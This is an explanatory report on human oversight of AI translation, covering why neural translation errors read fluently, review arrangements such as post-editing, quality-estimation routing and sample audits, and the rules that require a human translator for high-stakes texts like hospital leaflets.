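# Human Oversight of AI Translation and Information Processing

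## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Human oversight of AI translation and information processing, usually called keeping a "human in the loop", means having people check, correct or stop the output of AI systems that translate, summarise and sort text. Hospitals, courts, immigration offices, newsrooms and encyclopedias now use such systems. The main case is machine translation (MT), which is translation by software. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that MT had more than a billion users by 2021 and that 99.97% of its users are not professional translators. It also cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom, a third of whom had used MT at work, mostly in health and social care. Few had formal training in it, and many relied on their own devices and on public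 tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

Many people believe a human must stay involved wherever a mistranslation could do serious harm. To judge that view, readers need to know something about how translation systems work and what the human is there to do.

### How machines translate, and why wrong translations read well

Developers build a neural MT system from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Training, as Toral (2024), in *How Machine Translation Works*, explained to an audience of literary translators, consists of making the system predict the translation. The network turns the source sentence into numbers and combines them with a great many other numbers that training has fixed. The result is a probability for every word that could come next. The software picks a likely word, appends it and repeats the calculation until the sentence is complete. Pérez-Ortiz,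 Forcada and Sánchez-Martínez (2022), in *How neural machine translation works*, contrast this fairly simple arithmetic with the common picture of translation as an intellectual task. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation made of the words $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the model computes

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also works by predicting the next word. Its developers train it mostly on ordinary text rather than on sentence pairs, and the user gets a translation by asking for one.

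Fluent mistakes may arise because, in the formula, each new word depends on both the source $x$ and the words already written. A model trained on a great deal of Korean or Spanish can continue almost any sentence plausibly, so the words already written are often enough for it to write the language well. When the source contributes little, because a term is rare or the subject unfamiliar, the model tends to write a plausible continuation whether or not it is accurate. This basic procedure has no step that compares the meaning of the translation with that of the source.

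Translation researchers separate fluency from adequacy. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, define adequacy as the extent to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source. Fluency is whether the output is grammatical and natural in its own language. Suppose an English leaflet for patients leaving hospital says "Do not take these tablets with milk". A Korean translation could leave out the "not", or add a follow-up appointment that nobody made, and still be flawless Korean. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) classes skipped words as under-translation and invented content as hallucination, and cites an early finding that neural systems "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency". In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), human judges assessed German–English translations. On subjects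 outside the training material, they rated the older statistical systems more adequate and the neural ones more fluent. Those systems are long out of date, and the result doesn't show how often current models make such errors. But Gain and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still count fluent output that hides errors of meaning as a prominent problem of neural and LLM translation.

Monolingual users are the most exposed to such errors because they read only one of the two languages and so cannot compare a translation with its source. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) calls fluent but wrong translations "misleading" because these users can easily judge whether a translation is fluent but usually cannot tell whether it preserves the meaning of the source. Carpuat and colleagues report that clumsy wording tends to lower people's trust more than errors of meaning do. If a hospital asks a Korean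 speaker who knows no English to "look over" the leaflet, that person will therefore fix the awkward phrases but leave in the mistake about milk.

Measuring translation quality presents a similar difficulty. A common shortcut is to score how closely the output resembles a reference translation, which a human has written or corrected. Gain and colleagues examined COMET, a prominent metric that uses the source, the output and the reference together. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German into English, the wrong source lowered the average score from 0.89 to 0.85, while the wrong reference lowered it to 0.43. Across all the language pairs, the reference mattered more than ten times as much as the source. A high score therefore mainly shows that the output agrees with one reference translation and does not prove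 that it preserves the meaning of the source.

The two main alternatives are quality estimation (QE) and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). QE software predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. Gain and colleagues want it to become the primary method, though they grant that it often matches human judgement less well. In MQM, trained annotators mark each error by type and severity. Severity matters a good deal for a leaflet, because without it a stilted phrase and a missing "not" would each count as one error.

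### One leaflet, three arrangements

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where an operator has to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people supply the material for further training. With such varied origins, the phrase now means different things to different people.

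Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing these arrangements by the person's causal role instead of by a spatial metaphor. The distinction depends on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human *in* the loop, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A human *out of* the loop neither approves nor monitors the individual outputs.

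In the leaflet example, suppose the patient reads only Korean. In the first version of the ward's routine, the software drafts the translation and holds it until a reviewer releases it, so the leaflet is delayed if the reviewer is away. A reviewer is anyone who checks AI output before or after its use; a qualified reviewer also reads both languages and knows the subject. The reviewer may post-edit the draft, which means correcting it while comparing it with the English, or may only read and approve it. A nurse who does not read Korean cannot make that comparison. She can ask for a back-translation, in which software translates the Korean back into English for her to compare with the original, but this second machine output may itself be wrong.

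If the ward changes its routine so that the software prints each leaflet at once and the reviewer watches a list of what has gone out, she is on the loop. Baum and Laux distinguish intervention in real time, after the fact and in advance, and the timing makes a large difference here. If she spots the missing "not" while the patient is still at the desk, she can take the leaflet back. If she reads the week's leaflets on Friday, she can have the software changed, but the patient who got the faulty leaflet on Monday has already drunk the milk. A pharmacist who restricts the software to a list of approved phrases for dosing lines exercises control in advance, without seeing the individual leaflets.

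Finally, the patient goes home with the English leaflet and photographs it with a translation app. He reads the translation and acts on it, but he is monolingual and cannot check it, and nobody who could is involved. His presence therefore does not put a human in the loop in any useful sense.

It can be hard to tell from a screen whether a reviewer is "in" the loop or "on" it. A leaflet that waits for her approval looks much the same as one that goes out after ten minutes unless someone objects. But when she is away from her desk, the first leaflet is held, while the second can go out without review. The level of oversight can also vary within one system. The ward might require sign-off for doses but let visiting hours through unchecked, so that only the paragraph on doses has a human in the loop.

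*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) matches each arrangement to the pace of decisions, with approval in the loop for separate decisions that have plenty of time between them, monitoring for cases where human decisions may come too slowly, and full independence for cases where regular contact with an operator is impossible. For a leaflet, one would also want to consider how serious a mistake would be.

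Autonomy, the degree to which a system completes a task and puts its output into effect without a person's approval, increases along this sequence. It is separate from ability, so an excellent translation model has almost no autonomy if a reviewer must approve every sentence, while a crude phrase app has a great deal. The trend seems to be toward more autonomy. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop as confidence grows.

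### Approval, feedback and collaboration

A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. If the reviewer approves forty leaflets in a morning without reading them, she is still in the loop, because no leaflet goes out without her approval. Baum and Laux deny that this is oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) call it by its common name, rubber-stamping, in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes rubber-stamping more likely.

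Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop because, they argue, someone whose approval the process needs is part of it rather than its supervisor. Common usage is wider. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, for example, list both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as approaches to oversight. The wider usage fits translation better, because a qualified reviewer who compares both texts before release is monitoring and correcting in the ordinary sense. She still has to exercise judgement, which is the point worth keeping from the narrower definition.

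In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, aimed at reducing risk, in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law require it. This definition excludes two things that are often treated as oversight.

Some humans in the loop only give feedback for training. If a developer pays bilingual speakers to rate ten thousand Korean sentences and uses the ratings to improve the model, none of those speakers checks a translated leaflet before a patient reads it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) advise readers to ask whether "human in the loop" refers to training or to use, because learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". Some cases are mixed. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed logs of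 conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and who commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors were overseeing a live system after the fact, but their comments went into the model only once in three months, and they stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered. Feedback becomes oversight to the extent that it changes what the running system does, but even then it comes too late for the person who received the faulty answer.

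The other is collaboration. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) separates systems in which the AI decides and people correct it from systems in which a person decides and the AI assists. In its example of the second kind, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury and software warns that the patient has diabetes. A translator who writes the Korean leaflet herself and consults a machine about one awkward term is in the physician's position, because she has formed her own view of the text before she sees any output. A reviewer who starts from a finished machine draft has not, so a study showing that AI suggestions help translators work faster is not evidence that reviewers catch errors.

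### Three meanings of "essential"

The statement that human oversight is essential can express at least three claims, and people who argue about it often defend one and attack another. Faas and colleagues sort the reasons for oversight into ethical, legal and practical ones, but here it is more useful to sort the claims by what would disprove them.

On the *for-now* reading, oversight is essential because machines still make serious mistakes. This is an empirical claim, and the machine's error rate alone cannot settle it, because review also has to reduce errors. Let $e$ be the share of leaflets with a serious error, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $n$ the share of leaflets into which she introduces a serious error of her own. After review, the share with a serious error is $e(1-c)+n$, so review helps only if $ec > n$. Suppose 4% of leaflets contain a serious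 error, and the reviewer catches half of these but introduces serious errors into 0.5% of leaflets. The rate falls to 2.5%. If the machine improves until only 0.5% are wrong and she performs as before, review raises the rate to 0.75%. The worry that review can make things worse has some support outside translation. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. Correcting a translation involves both kinds of task, so the analysis does not settle whether review helps with leaflets. The arithmetic does show that the for-now claim can stop being true, and at different times for different languages and kinds of text.

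On the *permanent* reading, oversight will remain essential however good machines become, because some errors cannot be removed. The argument is that a text may not contain the information needed to translate it. Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. A faithful translation keeps the ambiguity where it can, but grammar sometimes forces a choice. If the leaflet also contained the line "Stop the tablets and call the ward if you feel dizzy", it would be unclear whether the patient should stop the tablets now or only if dizzy. Written Korean normally puts the condition before the action that depends on it, so translating the line naturally means choosing one meaning, and no amount of training on text will show which one the ward intended.

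This shows that no translator can be perfect working from that sentence alone. It does not show that a human reviewer is necessary, because she has the same sentence. She can telephone the ward, but software could also flag the line and send the ward a question. The claim that human reviewers will always be necessary therefore depends on people always being better at noticing such gaps or at filling them. Otherwise, the translation still needs someone who knows what the writer intended, but that person's role is to supply information rather than to oversee the work.

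On the *owed* reading, people are entitled to human involvement however accurate the system is. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives one version, in which a human in the loop provides assurance that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes another, from defence, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions regardless of technical capability. Benchmark results cannot refute such a claim. It depends on moral argument about what the patient can demand, and on whether the responsible person has any real power over the result. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and a reviewer with ten seconds per leaflet is plausibly in that position. Defenders of the claim must also explain why being answerable for a translated leaflet requires someone to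 read it, since a hospital could accept full liability for every leaflet without anyone doing so.

The report next covers the forms of oversight and the rules that require it, because these determine what the human is there to do. It then presents evidence on machine errors and on how well people detect them, which bears on the readings of oversight as temporary and as permanent. The argument from responsibility follows, and bears on the reading of oversight as something owed. AI agents, which carry out many steps without waiting for approval, complicate all three readings because they leave fewer moments at which a person could act.

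## Forms of human oversight, from full post-editing to sampling

A hospital that uses software to translate its leaflets can have a person oversee the work before the software runs, during drafting, between draft and release, or after patients receive the leaflets. The timing determines which errors the person can notice and how many hours of skilled work each leaflet takes. The table lists the common forms of oversight, and many organisations combine several.

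| Form | Who acts, and when | What the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the source | A writer or editor, before translation | The source text | Its wording, or the decision to use MT at all |
| Interactive translation | A translator, while the software writes | The source and a suggested continuation | Any word, as it appears |
| Full post-editing | A post-editor, once the draft is complete | The source and the draft | Anything |
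| Light post-editing | A post-editor, once the draft is complete | The source and the draft | Whatever makes the text hard to understand |
| Revision | A second linguist, after the first has finished | The source and the translation | Anything, up to a fresh translation |
| Review of the target text | A subject specialist, before release | The translation alone | Terms, wording and statements that look wrong |
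| Sign-off | A manager or clinician, at release | The finished text, perhaps with a record of earlier checks | Whether it goes out |
| Routing by QE | A reviewer, after software has picked sentences | The source and translation of those sentences | Anything in those sentences |
| Audit of samples | A reviewer, usually after release | The source and translation of a random selection | The selected items and future practice |
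| Correction after complaints | A translator, after someone reports a problem | The disputed passage | Later copies of the text |

ISO 17100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for translation services, does not cover raw machine translation output plus post-editing. A separate standard, ISO 18587, covers post-editing.

### Preparing the source text

Some errors are easiest to prevent by editing the English source text. A nurse who knows what the ward meant by the leaflet's ambiguous line about dizziness can rewrite it as "If you feel dizzy, stop the tablets and call the ward". She doesn't need to know Korean, and her one correction applies to every language the hospital translates into. An organisation can go further and write in a controlled language, which ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) defines as a subset of a natural language with restricted vocabulary and grammar,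 meant to reduce ambiguity and complexity.

The same standard requires a translation company to have a procedure for deciding, with the client where appropriate, whether a text suits MT and post-editing. This depends on the system, the language pair, the subject and the style. According to *ISO Blog 18587 Machine translation post editing*, by ATC, a British trade association of translation companies, the draft of the next edition adds a clause and an annex to help project managers decide. This decision is a form of oversight, though people seldom think of it as one, because it is the only point at which someone can prevent a text from being machine-translated at all.

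Neither measure prevents translation errors in a sentence that was already clear. For example, the software may drop the "not" from "Do not take these tablets with milk", even though the sentence needs no rewriting.

### Working on the draft

In interactive translation, the software proposes a sentence and the translator accepts it up to the first word she wants to change. She types her own word, the software proposes a new ending, and they repeat this until she is satisfied. Because the model predicts each word partly from those already written, including hers, one correction can repair the rest of the sentence. It can also leave a serious error in place, so she has to read every sentence to the end. For example, Korean marks a negative command on the verb, which normally comes last, so the software could follow her correct opening and still finish with "take" instead of "do not take".

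Post-editing begins with a complete draft, so the post-editor works with three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. ISO 18587 distinguishes two levels by their result. Full post-editing should give a product comparable to human translation, while light post-editing should give a "merely comprehensible text". The standard sets requirements only for full post-editing, covering the process, the competences and qualifications of post-editors, final verification and feedback. An informative annex covers light post-editing.

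Both definitions have a weakness when the machine output is fluent. A Korean leaflet that wrongly tells the patient to take the tablets with milk is comprehensible, so an editor who aims only at comprehensibility has no reason to change it. Light post-editing made more sense when mistranslations were easier to spot because they read badly. For a leaflet about medicines, a hospital would need to explicitly require editors to check doses, negations, names and numbers against the source. Full post-editing can't be verified from the number of edits, because a post-editor who changes nothing may have checked every sentence of a good draft against the source, or none of them.

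An error missed in the leaflet can also spread to later translations. Many translators use a translation memory, which stores earlier sentence pairs and suggests them when a similar sentence turns up. ISO 18587 leaves each company and its clients to decide whether to store post-edited sentences there. If they do, the software may later suggest the mistake about milk in a sentence that a human has apparently approved.

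ISO is revising the standard and has renamed its subject "non-human translation output" in the draft. DIN (2026), the German standards body, is inviting public comment until 11 November 2026. The 2017 edition justified human post-editing on the basis that no MT system's output equalled human translation. That reason supports post-editing only while MT falls short of human translation, and it was based on the systems available in 2017.

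### Seven assistants and one translator

Researchers are also trying to make the post-editor's job easier. For *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six professional translators, who all relied mainly on chatbots for everyday AI help. One complained that a chatbot often rewrites everything at once, so he could not tell whether it had fixed a term or only changed the style, and had to recheck the text.

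CHORUS replaces the single chatbot with seven LLM agents, each with its own instructions. Each agent handles one concern adapted from MQM: accuracy, terminology, fluency, style, suitability for the audience, local conventions or layout. The translator sees the source, a machine draft she can edit, and the agents' suggestions, shown as changes to her current wording. Whenever she edits the draft, the system updates the suggestions to fit the new version and moves the agents most relevant to her goal up the list. She can take a suggestion, ignore it or ask that agent for another, and she decides the final wording. The system also estimates how much effort each edit took from pauses, keystrokes and repeated attempts. It includes the five most laborious edits as examples in later instructions, so she does not have to keep restating her preferences.

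Wang and colleagues tested the design with 30 licensed English–Chinese translators. Each worked on literary, news, social media or speech sentences, sometimes with CHORUS and sometimes with an ordinary GPT-5.3 chat window, and never saw the same sentence twice. GPT-5.3 supplied the first draft in both conditions. The translators took 33.8% less time with CHORUS (95% confidence interval roughly 23% to 43%). BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, rose from 34.90 to 37.98, and COMET rose from 0.837 to 0.852. Twenty-two of the 30 translators scored higher with CHORUS on each measure.

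This is good evidence that the workflow saves time for one language pair, but weaker evidence about oversight. Both scores mainly reflect how closely a translation resembles a reference translation, as Gain and colleagues showed for COMET. The study did not count the serious errors that translators left in. It also used single sentences, so it could not test for contradictions between paragraphs, which can occur in a leaflet. Because CHORUS differed from the chat window in its interface as well as its agents, Wang and colleagues credit the gains to the whole workflow. They also warn against over-reliance on the agents' suggestions in high-stakes settings. A translator who gets used to seven agents may well stop looking for problems that none of them has flagged.

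### A second reader, and a signature

ISO 17100 is stricter about second readers than about any other part of the process. ISO's *Translation services* (2015) orders the work as translation, check, revision, review, proofreading, and final verification and release. *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (Barros, 2017) gives the clearest account of what each step requires. In it, a senior reviser at the UN compares her organisation's practice with the standard clause by clause.

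The translator first checks her own work in full. A different person then revises it by comparing it with the source, correcting it and, if necessary, having it translated again. Translators must have a degree in translation, another degree plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. Revisers need the same qualifications, plus experience in the subject. Review and proofreading take place only if the client's specifications include them.

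ISO 17100 uses "review" more narrowly than this report does, to mean that a subject specialist reads the translation without comparing it with the source. For the Korean leaflet, this could be a pharmacist who reads Korean but no English. If she knows that milk interferes with the drug, she will query the instruction to take the tablets with milk, and she may also notice an impossible dose. She cannot tell that the software invented a follow-up appointment on Tuesday, because such an appointment is plausible. Target-text review therefore catches mainly errors that contradict what the specialist knows.

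Compulsory revision is expensive. The three certified companies Barros surveyed counted it among the most challenging changes the standard had brought. The UN met the revision requirement only in part, because it sent only junior translators' work to a second person. In effect, it decided how much to check by how far it trusted the translator. That policy is reasonable for people with a known record, but applying it to software would require a similar record for each language and kind of text.

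For MT, it is unsettled whether a post-editor counts as the translator or the reviser. ATC's *ISO Blog 17100 Translation Services Review* lists this among the likely disputes in the update of ISO 17100. If post-editing counts as revision, one person reads both the source and the translation before publication, but if it counts as translation, two people do. Suppose each reader catches 80% of serious errors, a made-up figure. One reader would miss 20% of them, and two would miss 4% if their misses were unrelated. In practice, both are likely to miss the same fluent mistakes, so a second reader probably helps less than this.

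Sign-off comes last and usually involves the least reading. Under ISO 17100, a project manager verifies before delivery that the job meets its specifications, such as the right language, the right format and the agreed steps. She can release the leaflet or hold it, and she doesn't need to know Korean. Barros found that UN project managers did not perform this verification, the only area in which she recorded outright non-compliance. What a signature means morally is a matter for the argument from responsibility, but how well it protects the patient depends entirely on the checks done before it.

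### Routing by quality estimation

A ward with one Korean reviewer may have more text than she can read. Routing lets software decide what she reads. A QE system scores each translated sentence, the ward sets a threshold, sentences below the threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest go straight into the leaflet. There is then a human in the loop for some sentences and nobody at all for the others. (Some products show QE warnings to monolingual users instead, which raises separate problems.)

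An example with invented numbers shows what this costs in errors. Out of $N = 1{,}000$ sentences, 30 contain a serious error, so the error rate $e$ is 3%. QE sends 200 sentences to the reviewer, and these include 21 of the 30 errors, so the router's sensitivity $s$ is 70%. The reviewer catches 80% of the serious errors she sees, which is her detection rate $r$. An error gets corrected only if the router sends it *and* the reviewer catches it, so the number that remains is

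$$N e\,(1 - s r) = 1{,}000 \times 0.03 \times (1 - 0.7 \times 0.8) = 13.2.$$

With no review, all 30 errors would remain. If she read every sentence, $s$ would be 1 and 6 errors would remain. Of the 13.2 errors that remain with QE routing, she saw but missed 4.2 and QE never sent her the other nine, so better training for her cannot bring the total below nine. The router still helps, because 200 sentences picked at random would contain about six of the errors, and about 25 would remain after her review.

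However, patients read whole leaflets rather than single sentences. At 20 sentences per leaflet, 1,000 sentences make 50 leaflets, and 13 scattered errors would leave about a quarter of them with an error.

The ward can raise $s$ by sending more sentences. The next table continues the invented example, with the reviewer's detection rate fixed at 80%. Its last column shows how many more sentences the reviewer must read to correct each further error.

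| Sentences sent | Serious errors among them | Errors left after review | Extra sentences read per extra error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | – |
| 100 | 14 | 18.8 | 9 |
| 200 | 21 | 13.2 | 18 |
| 400 | 27 | 8.4 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 6 | 250 |

The price of each correction rises because QE sends reviewers the most suspicious sentences first. If a sentence costs 50 pence to check, the last step costs £125 for each serious error corrected. A shop translating a thousand product reviews would stop well before that. A hospital should probably keep going, since £125 is little to pay to prevent a patient from taking a medicine wrongly. Routing is easiest to defend where errors do little harm or where there are too few reviewers to check everything, whatever the budget.

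The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every workload. If reading all 1,000 sentences tired her so much that her detection rate fell below 56%, full review would leave more errors than routing. She may also do worse on the errors that QE misses, because subtle errors are hard for both. If she caught only half of those nine, full review would leave 8.7 errors instead of 6. And if she introduced a serious error into 0.5% of the sentences she handled, full review would add five errors and routing one, bringing the totals to 11 and 14.2. A later section reviews the evidence on how often real reviewers catch errors.

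### How well quality estimation finds serious errors

The available evidence on QE is hard to convert into a value for $s$. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, asked LLMs to mark translation errors in the manner of MQM. The LLMs marked too many. GPT-4o, for instance, marked 3.29 errors per segment (a sentence or short passage), while human annotators marked 1.59. Over-marking is tolerable in a router because it mainly wastes the reviewer's time, and the paper cites earlier work in which an LLM found a high share of major errors. It is more worrying for the leaflet that GPT-4o did not identify omissions until the researchers put an example of one into its instructions.

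They then trained smaller QE models on error annotations, some from GPT-4o and some from people, and compared the models' scores with human ones. For segments that people had rated below 0.8 out of 1, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.71, depending on the model and the language pair, but for segments rated 0.9 or higher, it was between –0.16 and 0.02. Some of that drop is statistical, because scores within a narrow band differ too little to correlate strongly. But more than half of the test segments were rated 0.9 or higher. QE of this kind can find plainly bad translations but gives little help in choosing among good ones, and as MT improves, more of its output will be good. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

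Researchers have begun to test the routing decision. WMT26 (2026), the latest edition of an annual machine translation competition, introduced a task in which systems must identify segments fit to publish without further human intervention. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators gave it a score of at least 85 and marked no errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry in which a small LLM searches each segment for errors in three passes. The system calls the segment error-free only if no errors remain after it merges the results.

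The test is stricter than a ward needs in counting mistakes of style as errors, but looser in that its main measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), combines missed errors and false alarms in one number. MCC runs from –1 to 1 and suits data in which one class is rare. Simple accuracy would be useless in the ward's example, where a router that sent nothing to the reviewer would classify about 97% of sentences correctly. But MCC can hide how many errors would reach a patient. The router in the example, which flags 200 sentences and catches 21 of the 30 errors, has an MCC of about 0.22. A router that flagged only 20 sentences and caught six errors would have a slightly higher MCC, about 0.23, yet leave some 25 errors after review. WMT26 also plans to report precision and recall, and for high-stakes use the share of serious errors caught deserves far more attention than MCC.

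Test material is also a problem for less common languages. To develop a system for English into Northern Sámi, *Pterodactyl* (2026) damaged half of 2,000 segments with random punctuation errors, omissions and inserted words. A system may learn to spot such damage and still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. A hospital that relies on routing therefore has to measure $s$ on its own leaflets by having a qualified reviewer read some of the sentences that QE let through.

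### Auditing a sample

An audit mainly gives the hospital an estimate of the rate of serious errors in its translations. A qualified reviewer compares a random sample of all its translations with their sources and counts the serious errors. If she finds one, the hospital can recall that leaflet, look for similar cases or change the software. The audit does almost nothing for the leaflets outside the sample. With a 5% sample and a detection rate of 80%, she would find about 4% of all serious errors.

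When a sample turns up no errors at all, a simple calculation called the rule of three shows how much comfort to take from it. If the true share of items with a serious error is $p$, the chance that $n$ random items contain none is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible, set this chance to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

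When a sample of $n$ leaflets contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, an error-free sample would occur less than 5% of the time. After 300 error-free leaflets, the hospital can say that the rate is probably below 1%. To say that it is probably below 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 error-free leaflets. A single error in the sample raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

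A small audit that finds no errors is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In the routing example, QE passed 800 sentences that contained nine serious errors. A reviewer with perfect judgement who checked a random 100 of them would find no serious errors about three times in ten, and the ward might then conclude that the router was safe. But by the rule of three, 100 clean sentences give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, which would still allow up to 24 serious errors among the 800.

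The rule also holds only if the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If she catches a share $r$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(nr)$, so 300 apparently clean leaflets and a detection rate of 80% give 1.25% instead of 1%. The sample must also be drawn at random from the output the hospital wants to judge. If it contains 30 leaflets in each of ten languages and all are clean, the overall bound is 1%, but the bound for Korean alone is 10%. An audit applies only to the version of the software that was tested, so if the supplier changes the model in March, a clean sample from February no longer supports any bound.

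### Correction after complaints

The last form of oversight relies on someone noticing an error once the translation is in use. ISO 17100 requires a translation company to have a process for handling clients' comments, assessing their satisfaction, making corrections and redelivering the work. According to Barros, the UN language services do this and reissue published documents with a record of the reasons. This costs little as a supplement to earlier checks, and the record can show which texts and languages need closer review.

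Feedback as the only check fails the people who most need protection. The client in ISO's sense is whoever commissions the translation, here the hospital, whose staff cannot read the Korean. The patient can read it but cannot compare it with the English. If a fluent mistranslation instructs him to take his tablets with milk, he has no reason to complain until he becomes ill, and even then he may not suspect the translation. Awkward wording is much more likely to bring a complaint, because any Korean reader can see it. A hospital that hears nothing from its Korean patients therefore has some evidence that its leaflets read well, but very little that they are accurate.

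## High stakes and the rules that require a human

If a human must stay involved wherever a mistranslation could do serious harm, hospitals and courts need a way to tell which texts those are. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have set different rules for which texts need human review. An American hospital that machine-translates the leaflet about tablets and milk must have a qualified translator review it, while the EU's AI Act probably doesn't require any review.

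### Four features

The stakes of a translation depend on how severe the harm from an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether someone would notice the error in time, and whether the person harmed chose the risk.

Severity depends on the worst error that could plausibly occur, and that error may be very small. In *Machine Translation*, a guide for American state courts, Spulak (2025) gives the example of a wrong hearing date. A person who misses the hearing may face arrest or lose the case by default. This harm is more serious than one that a refund or an apology could put right, because it is harder to reverse.

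Whether people notice a translation error depends on which languages they can read. Staff of the National Center for State Courts, which published Spulak's guide, watched a trial in which a translation tool kept rendering "court" as a place to play sports. The wrong word confused visitors, but court employees couldn't see the problem because they didn't know the language.

A person can choose to rely on machine translation only if they know a machine did the translating and have a real alternative. A tourist who points an app at a menu knows he is using a machine and can ask the waiter instead. A patient whose nurse hands her a Korean leaflet that isn't labeled as machine-translated doesn't know a machine was used and has no other way to get the information.

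The software's error rate is not one of the four features. A better system makes an error less likely, but the error does just as much harm when it happens. Let $h$ be the harm that remains after people have put right whatever they can, and $d$ the chance that someone notices the error in time without a formal review. The first three features then combine into $(1-d)\,h$. With $e$ again the rate of serious errors and $c$ the share that a reviewer catches, review before use prevents on average

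$$e\,c\,(1-d)\,h.$$

The formula excludes choice because choice affects who may accept a risk rather than how large the risk is. A patient can decide for himself to rely on an app, but a hospital can't make that decision for him by saying nothing.

### Five cases

| Text | Severity | Can anyone reverse it? | Who would notice in time? | Did the person choose the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product list in an online shop | Usually a wrong purchase | Yes, with a refund | The customer, when the parcel arrives | Largely |
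| Discharge instructions | Illness, sometimes death | Often only in part | Probably nobody | No |
| Asylum statement | Return to a dangerous country | On appeal, but seldom after removal | Someone who reads both languages, if anyone does | Rarely |
| Consent form for surgery | An operation the patient would have refused | Usually not | An interpreter who talks it through | Only in appearance |
| Emergency with no interpreter | Death or lasting injury | Often not | Perhaps the patient, from what happens next | No |

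Most of the product list is low-stakes, but a customer with an allergy could die if a word were missing from the line about nuts. The definition therefore works better when applied to passages than to whole documents. A shop could leave most of its list unchecked and pay someone to compare the allergen lines with the original.

An asylum statement is high-stakes even when its wording looks ordinary, because officials may compare it with what the applicant says later. If translation software turns "my uncle's house" into "my house", the applicant can seem to have changed his story. (A later section covers reported cases.) He may be able to appeal a refusal, but first he has to discover that the translation caused it.

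A consent form is meant to let the patient accept or refuse a risk, but a signature is weak evidence that he made that choice. If the translation omits the risk of nerve damage, he has not accepted that risk, even if he signed the form. Nor has he accepted the risk of translation errors if the software also mistranslated the warning about them.

High stakes make a check valuable, but whether it should come before or after use depends on how much harm the delay would do. Emergencies are the hardest case for the view that high stakes always require review before use. Suppose a paramedic asks about allergies through a translation app. The stakes are very high, but waiting for a translator also does harm. With invented figures of $e = 5\%$, $c = 80\%$ and $d = 20\%$, a prior check would prevent 3.2% of $h$ on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if the delay would do less harm than that, which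 seems unlikely if the patient is struggling to breathe. A ward that can prepare its leaflet the afternoon before discharge loses almost nothing by waiting, so even a small chance of error justifies the check.

### The American health-care rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money or that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs. The regulation that implements its language provisions appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. As of 20 July 2026, it required a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

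- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The first trigger concerns stakes and covers the leaflet, the consent form and probably a notice that insurance is about to end. The second applies when accuracy is essential, which gives a hospital little help because that is what it needs to determine. The third concerns the chance of error rather than the harm it could cause. Since one trigger is enough, a technical description of the hospital's new scanner needs a reviewer even if no patient will ever act on it. The rule makes no exception for very accurate software.

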